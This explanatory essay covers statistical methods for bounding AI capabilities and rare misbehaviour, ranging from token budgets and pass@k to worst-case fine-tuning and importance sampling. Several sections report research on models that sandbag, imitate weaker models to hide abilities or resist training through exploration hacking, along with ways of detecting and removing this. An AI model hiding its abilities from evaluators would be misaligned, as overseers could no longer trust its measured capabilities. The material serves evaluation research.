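Most evaluations stop a run once it has used a set number of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the security firm Irregular set this limit much higher than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, which a serious attacker could easily afford.

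A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person would take. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon at 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14. AISI recommends plotting the score against the budget, and treating the score at the largest budget as a lower bound if the curve is still rising there.

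More computation doesn't always help. METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and its time horizon barely changed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets helped agents on attacking tasks but didn't meaningfully improve their performance on a test of investigating attacks. In that test, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the key piece of evidence.

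McFadyen and colleagues compared several ways of using computation in the same setup. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model ran ten times on each task, and in five of those runs it received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct. The table shows the average gains in percentage points.

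| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Repeated answers within a run | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | +11.7 (1M to 10M) | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 (64K to 5M) | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | +0.3 (16K to 10M) | +14.2 | +28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | +0.3 (16M to 30M) | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | +1.3 (7.3M to 10M) | +10.4 | +6.3 |

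The columns overlap, so their gains can't be added. Budgets on the two software benchmarks less than doubled, because testers already allow large ones there. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. Still, a lab that tried only larger budgets on HealthBench would have found almost no gain and missed the large one that came from allowing ten separate runs. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold throughout and call their results a conservative lower bound.

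### More attempts

The last column of the table counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeds. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of solving the task, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Testers don't know p. They make n attempts, count c successes, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success:

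pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose the lab's model solves one hacking task in 2 of 12 attempts. Its pass@1 is 2/12, or 17%. Its pass@5 is 1 − 252/792, or 68%, and its pass@10 is 98%. Putting 2/12 into the simpler formula gives 60% for five attempts, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

A test's score is the average over its tasks, so pass@1 alone doesn't determine pass@10. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, its pass@10 is 97%. If it always solves 12 of the tasks and never solves the other 28, its pass@10 is still 30%.

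Developers also choose different values of k. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 attempts in OpenAI's cyber tests of o3, 30 in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 10 in the British and American institutes' tests of o1. A reader can't compare such scores without adjusting for k.

Whether k attempts are a fair model of a real user depends on the situation. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker who has copied a program to a private computer can try to break it as often as they like, starting afresh each time. But an attacker guessing passwords on a live website may lock the account after a few failures, so Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for attacks of this kind.

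The user must also be able to recognize a success. An attacker can tell that an exploit works because it gives them access. A novice who gets ten different laboratory protocols from a model, only one of them correct, may not know which to follow. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting the model answer repeatedly added 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it wasn't. Even the 9-point gain depends on a grader that credits any correct answer the model gave along the way, whereas a real user would have to pick out the correct one.

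### Fine-tuning and refusals

Further training can raise the lower bound more than any prompt, especially for weaker models. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for hacking competitions. The model solved 7.7% of the tasks in one benchmark on the first attempt, compared with 2.0% for a similar-sized model without that training.

Wei and colleagues asked what an attacker could do with eight hours on one high-end AI chip and no outside help. They let an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, make more attempts, take more steps, rewrite its own prompts, train on its own successful solutions and redesign its own workflow. Within that budget, its success rate on a set of high-school hacking problems rose by more than 40% relative to its starting rate. The model was small even for 2025, so the size of the gain may not carry over to today's best models.

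Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. A model trained to decline harmful requests may refuse to attempt a hacking task, and counting that refusal as a failure measures willingness instead of ability. A developer can avoid this by testing a version that never had refusal training, or by training the refusals away. Outside testers without that access may have to rely on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the training. They should at least report refusals separately from failed attempts.

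How hard testers should try to elicit a capability depends on who might misuse the model. AISI matches its elicitation to the skills, knowledge and computing resources of different kinds of attackers. One developer makes a similar commitment in its safety framework, which mentions fine-tuning, groups of cooperating agents and any tools that maximize performance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework 75% on this point. The framework didn't specify the resources attackers were assumed to have or how much compute the developer would use for fine-tuning.

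### Choosing the best of many methods

Testers who follow this advice will try many methods and report the best result. If they use the same tasks to choose the best method and to score it, the score will be too high on average, because luck usually contributes to the top result. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose the lab tries ten prompts and scaffolds on its 40 hacking tasks, and each would solve 30% of such tasks in the long run. If their results are independent, the best of the ten will solve 16 or 17 tasks on average, or about 41%. If the lab then computes a one-sided 95% lower bound for that method as if it had tried no others, the bound will exceed the true 30% about 28% of the time, instead of at most 5%. Real methods tend to succeed on the same tasks, which makes the problem smaller.

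The cleanest solution is to choose the method on one set of tasks and report its score on another. Wei and colleagues developed their agents on 54 tasks and tested them on 36 others. Splitting the tasks makes the result less precise. If the lab splits its 40 tasks in half and the chosen method solves 6 of the 20 held-back tasks, the lower bound is 14%, whereas solving 12 of 40 would give 18%.

The lab could instead keep all 40 tasks together and apply the Bonferroni correction for ten methods. If the best method solved 17 tasks, the lower bound would fall from 29% to 23%. The lab has to count every method it tried, including those it abandoned.

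Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on public leaderboards, where the competition is mostly between models. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, found the top scorer on that sample, and measured how far its score on the sample exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. After adjusting for the smaller size of the samples, they estimated that top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, was 0.9 points. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so with 40 tasks instead of 500 it would be about three and a half times as large, other things being equal.

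Prompt selection can have a similar effect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched automatically for good prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt scored on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value. Some of that gap may be a real advantage, because the reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, with nearly equal weights for prompts that score similarly. Even an unbiased score for the best prompt could therefore exceed it.

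The winner's curse affects claims about how often a method will succeed on new tasks, but it doesn't change which tasks the model has already solved. If ten methods between them solve 25 of the lab's 40 tasks, the model can solve those 25, provided the successes are genuine. An attacker who can try all ten methods and recognize a success could solve them too. The lab could report 25 out of 40 as the result of ten attempts per task, but not as the success rate of its best method.

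### When tests lag behind models

A lower bound also goes out of date as developers release stronger models. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this process. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and take the highest level that any test has detected as the lower bound. How far it trails the true level depends on the tests' sensitivity at each level, r(u). If the true level is y, the chance that the tests have detected nothing above level a is

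exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from a to y.

When sensitivity has the same value k at every level, the average shortfall settles at 1/k. Tests with k = 2 then fall short of the true capability by half a level on average, and tests with k = 0.5 by two levels.

Now suppose that policy requires action at level 5 and that models gain one level per time step. The sensitive tests detect the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps. The weak ones take an average of 1.5 steps when they detect it, and have an 8% chance of still missing it when models reach level 10. If evaluators have few tests for the highest levels, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing rises to 9% for the sensitive tests and to exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or 41%, for the weak ones.

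Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should spread their effort between tests near the current frontier and much harder ones. Evaluators who only write tests slightly above the last detected level rely on an estimate that is already too low and falls further below models' actual capability over time. If they only test for a distant threshold, they get little warning as models approach it. Evaluators who start late also have less time to build the tests and have seen less of the trend.

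The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to determine. Their model also assumes that tests never detect a capability that isn't there. In practice, one leaked answer or successful cheat at a high level could push the estimate above the truth, and because the estimate never falls, it would stay too high until models caught up.

Real tests fall behind as they do in the model. Someone writing for METR, replying to the critical LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, agreed that METR had too few long tasks to measure the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 accurately. Fixed token budgets have a similar effect because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released in the year to mid-2026, AISI found that the growth trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task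 than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who kept the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' abilities and how fast they were improving.

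## Upper bounds on capability

When a model fails a task, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not bring the ability out. The failed run looks the same in both cases.

### The impossibility argument

Barnett and Thiergart base their case against upper bounds on this ambiguity, and large elicitation gaps have appeared often enough to take the worry seriously. A model can also learn from material in its prompt, so one that is only partly competent at each part of a dangerous task might learn the rest while working on it. And testers only look for threats they have thought of. A language model also trained on genomic data, for example, might spot biological threats that humans miss.

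The objection is weaker for some risks than for others. For human misuse, evaluators only have to find the capabilities that attackers could find, so Barnett and Thiergart accept that a bound is possible in principle if evaluators are better at finding them. Evaluators might have access that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that never refuses or permission to fine-tune it. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model's weights (its learned numbers). When the risk is a model acting on its own, there is no attacker to outperform, and the model might use abilities that no human knew how to draw out.

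In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a version of the argument. Mahran describes an agent by the inputs it can tell apart. Suppose a model can tell apart everything its evaluator can, and more. If it knows how the evaluator perceives things, it can ignore the extra distinctions and answer as a weaker model would. A model that perceives less than its evaluator can't pretend to perceive more, because it has to treat two inputs the same if they look the same to it, and an evaluator who tries both will notice. Behavioral tests can therefore expose a weakness, but they can never reveal that a model is hiding an ability if it copies a weaker model exactly. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behavioral tests alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperated.

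The theorem concerns what a model could in principle do undetected. It doesn't establish whether a real model could compute such a perfect imitation. Because it treats a fine-tuned model as a new agent, it also doesn't rule out that training could make the imitation fail.

### Forecasts instead of guarantees

Evaluators largely accept that they can't rule abilities out. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers and governments, acknowledges this in its essay *The Evals Gap* (2024). It notes that developers search hard for jailbreaks before a release, yet users still tend to find one within hours or days. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that established evaluation methods can't estimate a model's worst-case risks with high confidence.

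*The Evals Gap*, in a discussion with readers, nevertheless considers a weaker kind of upper bound achievable. It gives up on guaranteeing that a model will never do something, whatever elicitation techniques people invent, and proposes that evaluators forecast a range of capability instead. If the 95% upper end of the range crosses an agreed level, the developer treats the model differently. To make the forecast, an evaluator who has spent a million dollars and ten person-years on elicitation would predict what ten, a hundred or a thousand times that effort could achieve, allow for progress in technique, and check how wrong earlier predictions were.

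The reply is right that a decision doesn't need certainty. But a 95% forecast has a known error rate only if it is based on a track record of many comparable models, measured before and after the extra effort. Evaluators could build such a record for ordinary under-elicitation. For models that hide abilities on purpose, the record would have to include models that had done so successfully. By definition, nobody has detected those, so Barnett and Thiergart's objection still stands for deliberate hiding.

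### Standing in for the attacker and for the model

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets out what an argument for an upper bound would have to contain. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on some measure of harm for particular models in a particular deployment. The procedure has four steps, shown here for the lab with the 40 hacking tasks.

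1. The lab specifies a risk metric, such as the number of company networks that a customer could break into each month with the model's help.
2. It constructs a proxy task that resembles the real one or includes easier parts of it. The 40 hacking tasks are the proxy.
3. It elicits the model's capabilities to get an upper bound on performance at the proxy task.
4. It extrapolates from the proxy task to the risk metric.

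Sampling statistics help only with part of the third step. The fourth step rests almost entirely on argument, because real networks are not a random sample from any test set.

In the elicitation step, the lab tests a stand-in because it can't test every customer or observe how the model will behave in future situations. The stand-in, which Redwood calls a "bounding adversary", must be at least as dangerous as the customers, or the model in those situations. If the stand-in can't reach a dangerous score, neither can they.

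To evaluate the risk of human misuse, a red team plays the part of the attackers. Redwood imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each is probably more skilled, so the terrorists probably can't do anything with the model that the contractors can't. An outsider can check much of this argument by asking who was on the team and how long they worked. The argument gets weaker as the attackers get stronger. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators may not match a nation state, and that they can't easily find out how skilled the best nation states are, because that information is classified.

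Bounding the model's own behavior is harder. Something in deployment could bring out behavior that never appeared in testing. As a stand-in, the lab uses a version of the model that it has prompted or trained to do the dangerous task as well as possible. The lab then has to argue that this version does the task at least as well as the original ever would in deployment.

### Sandbagging and the conditions for removing it

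A model may underperform for mundane reasons, such as a general aversion to harmful tasks or a tendency to imitate how a typical human would do them. Redwood expects ordinary training to help remove most of these habits, because they show up across many tasks and a developer can include some dangerous ones in training. Sandbagging is the main threat to an upper bound because a model could confine it to the few tests that matter most and do its best everywhere else.

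A lab could argue that its model isn't sandbagging. Redwood lists three kinds of evidence for this: the model can't work out how to sandbag, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it fails hard questions more often than easy ones, as honest models do. The first is getting harder to use. Redwood judged the models of its time barely capable of the reasoning that sandbagging requires, but *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back during training when they have enough information about their situation.

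Otherwise, the lab can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and measure it again. The new score supports an upper bound only if several conditions hold.

- The model must hold back on the training tasks too, so that training has something to correct. Suppose a lab splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test half, training never touches the problem.
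- The training signal must punish holding back. Human demonstrations have to be as good as the model's real best, and human graders have to be able to tell a weak attempt from a strong one. This fails for abilities beyond human level. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can write training examples of a type of software flaw that nobody has discovered.
- Training must then remove the behavior. A model might recognize that it didn't write the demonstrations and perform well only on text like them. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, it might avoid ever trying the approach that works, so that there is nothing to reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking.
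- Whatever sandbagging remains must be small enough to tolerate. A model that holds back on one task in a thousand barely affects the average training score, but that one task may be the dangerous one.

### Experiments on removing it

Researchers test these conditions by building models to hide an ability. Because they know how well the model performs when it isn't hiding the ability, they can check whether elicitation recovers its full performance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), an early study of this kind, found that training on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough, while reinforcement learning was somewhat less reliable.

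*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it classified two of the five correctly.

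Removing the sandbagging was much easier than identifying it. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task brought out the full hidden performance of both sandbaggers, although the team ran out of time to try this on one of them during the contest. Honest models sometimes improved as well, by 10 percentage points in two cases. Someone trying to catch a sandbagger can't tell the two kinds of improvement apart, but this matters much less for an upper bound, since the lab can use the higher score whatever caused the increase. Training on other tasks didn't reliably help, and training away refusals didn't help at all.

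Two successes out of two would establish, with 95% confidence, only that the method works on more than 22% of similar models. Taylor and colleagues say that they can't offer statistical guarantees, and that capabilities may be easier to elicit from models built to underperform than from models that sandbag without having been built to.

Jang and colleagues tested a harder case, with models they had trained to resist reinforcement learning. On a coding test, the unmodified model passed about 65% of the checks and the version that held back passed about 20%. Reinforcement learning barely changed the score of the most strongly trained version. Supervised training on complete correct solutions recovered the ability within about 100 steps, and within about 10 on a biology test. They acknowledge that a lab may not have such solutions for the abilities it worries about most. A lab that reports a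 failed reinforcement learning run as evidence of inability should therefore say whether it also tried supervised training on correct solutions.

### Experiments on detecting it

A clinical test for people who fake memory problems could help detect models that deliberately underperform. Someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions scores about as well as chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 15 or fewer correct answers only about 1.1% of the time. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models told to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. A model that always picks option B scores close to chance, so the test would miss it.

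Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and independent researchers, look at the whole pattern of answers. Item response theory comes from human testing. It gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates weak from strong models. The chance of passing a question is then

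P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model with θ = 0 has an 88% chance of passing an easy question (a = 1, b = −2) and a 12% chance of passing a hard one (a = 1, b = 2). It has a 78% chance of passing only the easy question and a 1.4% chance of passing only the hard one. A model that often passes hard questions while failing easy ones therefore looks suspicious, even if its total score is normal. Psychologists call the check for this pattern person-fit.

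The team fitted the equation to eight safety benchmarks with 192 models. To imitate sandbagging, they told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They set the alarm to go off for 10% of honest models. When a model changed its behavior on only some questions, person-fit caught 80–100% of cases, depending on the wording of the instruction. When the model changed its behavior on every question, person-fit caught only 35%, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a different θ. A second check, which compares θ with the same model's earlier value, caught 84% of those. Together, the two checks caught 94–97% of all three types of sandbagging the team tried.

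These statistical results show how much a clean check should lower suspicion of sandbagging. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is sandbagging. If the suspected sandbagging is selective and person-fit catches 90% of such cases, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If the suspected sandbagging is uniform, a clean result lowers it only to about 3.7%.

Both figures rest on the assumption that a real sandbagger behaves like one following an instruction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their experiments don't show whether the method would catch a model trained to evade it. The models in their study also pretended to be safer than they were, not less capable, so the detection rates may not carry over to capability tests. The second check needs an earlier, honest score, which a new model doesn't have. Mahran also points out that a model that imitated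 a weaker one closely enough would produce the weaker model's normal pattern of answers. In the auditing contest, sandbaggers that had learned to copy a real weaker model were harder to detect than ones that had learned from instructions to underperform.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Attackers could retrain them to be as harmful as possible, so OpenAI tried to do it first. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) aimed to simulate an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger model to stop refusing, then trained one version to be good at biology and another at hacking.

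Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained models with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability, its level for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the biology version beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On outside biology tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average. The hacking version scored below o3 throughout, and its gain over the original model was within the margin of error. It completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other elicitation methods for hacking added at most four percentage points. The researchers extrapolated the curve of success against number of attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level hacking problems. They thought a well-funded attacker working offline might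 be able to make that many attempts, but that the number would deter an attacker who had to stay hidden on a live system.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in either area.

Worst-case fine-tuning produces a better upper bound than ordinary testing because the evaluators have the means and the motive to raise the model's capability. But they are still standing in for an attacker, and the study's confidence intervals don't account for the chance that someone else would train the model better. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was small and patchy, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training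 data. An attacker could improve on any of these.

Open weights also make it harder to keep the bound up to date. Redwood notes that no developer can simulate the entire machine learning research community, whose methods keep improving. It proposes bounding the risk for a short period, while the model and the available methods stay roughly fixed, and then testing again. If a new test gives a worrying result, a developer that hosts the model on its own servers can restrict access. OpenAI can retest gpt-oss, but it can't withdraw the weights it has already released.

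### Safety margins and expiry dates

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's safety framework, which describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and commits the developer to reassessing as techniques improve. A developer who accepts this needs a safety margin and an expiry date for the measurement.

Suppose the lab's policy requires action if a well-equipped attacker could get the model to solve 75% of tasks like the 40 in the lab's evaluation. The model solved 12 of the 40, and the upper end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 46.5%. When outside specialists worked on an older model, its score rose from 25% to 40%, which doubled its odds (successes per failure) from 1/3 to 2/3. The lab works with odds because multiplying them keeps the resulting success rate below 100%. Based on the past few years, it estimates that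 new elicitation methods multiply the odds by 1.5 every six months.

| Step | Odds | Upper bound | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score, 12 of 40 | 0.87 | 46.5% | Sampling statistics |
| Best elicitation available today (× 2) | 1.74 | 63.5% | One measured gap, assumed to carry over to this model |
| After six months (× 1.5) | 2.61 | 72.3% | Forecast |
| After twelve months (× 1.5 again) | 3.91 | 79.6% | Forecast |

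A success rate of 75% corresponds to odds of 3, which the bound reaches after about eight months. If the lab finished testing on January 1, its claim to be below the threshold would expire in early September. A lab that retests every six months has to allow for the odds growing by a factor of 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the upper end of its interval must be below 50% (odds of 1) on the day of the test. This is a safety margin of 25 percentage points, and the lab's upper end of 46.5% is just low enough.

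Only the first row has a confidence level. If better elicitation would triple this model's odds instead of doubling them, the claim expires after two months instead of eight. With 120 successes on 400 tasks, the interval would be narrower and the claim would last about 15 months, but the lab still wouldn't know whether the right factor was 2 or 3. To find out, it would need to measure the elicitation gap on several models, preferably including this one. If the model was sandbagging when it solved 12 tasks, even 46.5% isn't an upper bound on its capability.

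Developers also use margins to cover models they haven't built yet. They test for a weaker "precursor" ability and assume that if it's absent, somewhat larger models will be safe too. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the precursor, or after it but before the next scheduled test. A better elicitation method could also raise both abilities at once.

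METR published a dated bound of this kind in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To project how far OpenAI's models might get in the next six months, METR resampled its data many times, calculating a starting point and a growth rate each time, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had similar models in house well before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured value. METR thought most reasonable ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours, which it considered too short a time horizon for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own outside human control.

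The 97.5% describes the spread of growth rates and starting points in METR's data, on the assumption that the trend continues. METR said it could not rule out a break in the trend, and it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. It also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI that nobody had suppressed the model's capabilities and that OpenAI had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published those assumptions with the number, so readers can see which events would void the bound before April.

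## Misbehavior too rare to observe directly

By the rule of three, a lab needs about three million runs without misbehavior to claim with 95% confidence that its model misbehaves less than once in a million runs. If the model misbehaves in one run, the lab needs about 4.7 million runs in total. Estimating the rate precisely takes far more runs than showing it is below a limit, because the lab has to see the misbehavior many times. The standard error of an observed rate is roughly √(p/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of runs, so reducing it to a tenth of p takes about 100/p runs, or 100 million if the true rate is one in a million.

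| Rate | Clean runs needed to show the true rate is lower (95%) | Runs needed to measure it with a standard error of a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

At a million runs a day, even a rate of one in a million means about one failure a day.

Engineers met the same limit long before language models. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone could not confirm that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate would take about 340,000 years of failure-free running. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock raised the problem for driverless cars in 2016. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives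 the human rate as about 1.5 accidents per 100 million miles, evidently counting only fatal ones, given how low the figure is. A driverless car would have to drive 200 million miles without such an accident to show that it does better.

### Rare outputs and rare prompts

A misbehavior rate is an average over prompts:

rate = Σ (share of prompts that are x) × (chance of misbehavior on x)

A misbehavior rate of one in a million could mean that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaving on every prompt, since its words are generated partly at random, or that it misbehaves every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Rerunning a single ordinary prompt three million times would probably reveal the random failure, but it would reveal nothing about the rare prompts that always cause misbehavior. Researchers have therefore developed separate methods for rare outputs to a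 fixed prompt and for rare prompts in a population.

### Testing an altered copy of the model

For a fixed prompt, the lab can test an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The lab draws N outputs y_i from the altered copy and calculates

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ [p(y_i) / q(y_i)] × h(y_i)

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model gives output y, q(y) is the probability that the altered copy does, and h(y) is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The ratio p/q is the output's weight. If the altered copy is a thousand times more likely than the original to produce a harmful output, each appearance of that output counts as one thousandth of a failure. The lab can calculate p(y) and q(y) by multiplying the probabilities that each model assigns to the output's tokens.

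The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true rate. This requires only that the altered copy has some chance, however small, of producing every harmful output the original could produce.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by measuring how much ordinary testing misses. They gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The corresponding figures were 1.0% and 27.1% for Phi-4, and 0.3% and 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

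These percentages are very sensitive to errors by the grader, which was another AI model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would get at least one flag from false alarms alone. Olmo's 17.9% suggests false alarms were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of Llama's 74% could still be grading error. To measure rates near one in a million, evaluators would need a grader with a false-alarm rate well below that, or people to check every flag.

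To build the altered copies, Angell and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with refusing and partly removed it. They could also blend the altered copy with the original, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then drew 1,000 answers to each request. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

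That comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 direct samples was harmful, so it provides little evidence about rates far below one in 10,000, although Angell and colleagues report some, including one of five in a trillion. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained a model's weights to make rare events more likely. They tested this method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is impressive for such rare events, but an error that large could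 easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

### When the altered copy misses a kind of harm

Suppose the lab studies one office scenario in which its model deletes records once in a million runs. The lab alters a copy so that it deletes records in half its runs, and every way of deleting them becomes 500,000 times as likely. Each deletion then has a weight of two in a million. In 1,000 runs, the lab sees about 500 deletions and estimates

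500 × 0.000002 / 1,000 = 0.000001

The estimate is right, with a 95% interval from about 0.94 to 1.06 in a million. Direct testing would need a billion runs to be as precise.

Suppose the original model also falsifies records nine times in a million runs, so that its true misbehavior rate is ten in a million. The alteration that encourages deletion happens to discourage falsification, so the altered copy falsifies records only once in a million runs. There is a 99.9% chance that the lab's 1,000 runs include no falsification. In that case, the lab sees about 500 deletions, as before, and reports a rate of one in a million, a tenth of the true rate, with the same narrow interval.

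If a falsification does appear, it has a weight of 9 and raises the estimate to 0.9%, which is 900 times too high. Averaged over all possible tests, the estimate is exactly the true rate of ten in a million. But the lab runs only one test, which will almost always give an estimate that is a tenth of the true rate.

Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

variance = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

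Here μ is the true rate, r is the share of the altered copy's runs that misbehave, and χ² measures how much the altered copy's mix of misbehavior differs from the original's. When the model only deletes records, r is 0.5 and χ² is 0, so the standard error is about 3% of the true rate. Adding the falsifications raises χ² to about 405,000, and the standard error becomes about 28 times the true rate. The lab can't see this increase in its data, because it can only calculate a standard error from the weights it observed, and that estimate is still about 3%. Yang and colleagues say that observed weights can't be used to certify that the altered copy covers the kinds of misbehavior nobody has seen.

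Long outputs make the problem worse because small per-token differences multiply. If the altered copy gives each token of a 200-token reply 5% less probability than the original does, the reply has a weight of about 28,500.

Arief and colleagues proved that this kind of error can go unnoticed even in a simple setting. In their example, values follow a standard bell curve and any value above 4 or below −3 counts as a failure, so the true failure rate is about 0.14%. If the tester samples around 4, the estimate settles near 0.003% and its measured error looks small, because practically no sample lands below −3. They warn that the usual methods for finding a good sampler automatically have the same weakness. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate failure regions, where an adaptive sampler easily misses the third.

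### Ways to recover an upper bound

One precaution is to take some of the runs from the original model. If a tenth of the runs come from it, no output can have a weight above 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to derive a high-confidence bound on the failure rate of control systems.

The bound is valid, but it doesn't save the lab any runs on harms it hasn't found. Among 1,000 mixed runs, only about 100 come from the original model. If a kind of harm never appears, the lab can conclude only that its rate in the original model is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take 30 million mixed runs, ten times as many as direct testing. A cleverer alteration can't avoid this, because probabilities add up to one. Making some outputs more likely makes others less likely, and the undetected harm may be among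 those.

Angell and colleagues blend the two models token by token, which limits the weight of each token rather than the weight of the whole output. If the original model has a 10% share, the limit is 10 for one token but 10^100 for a 100-token reply.

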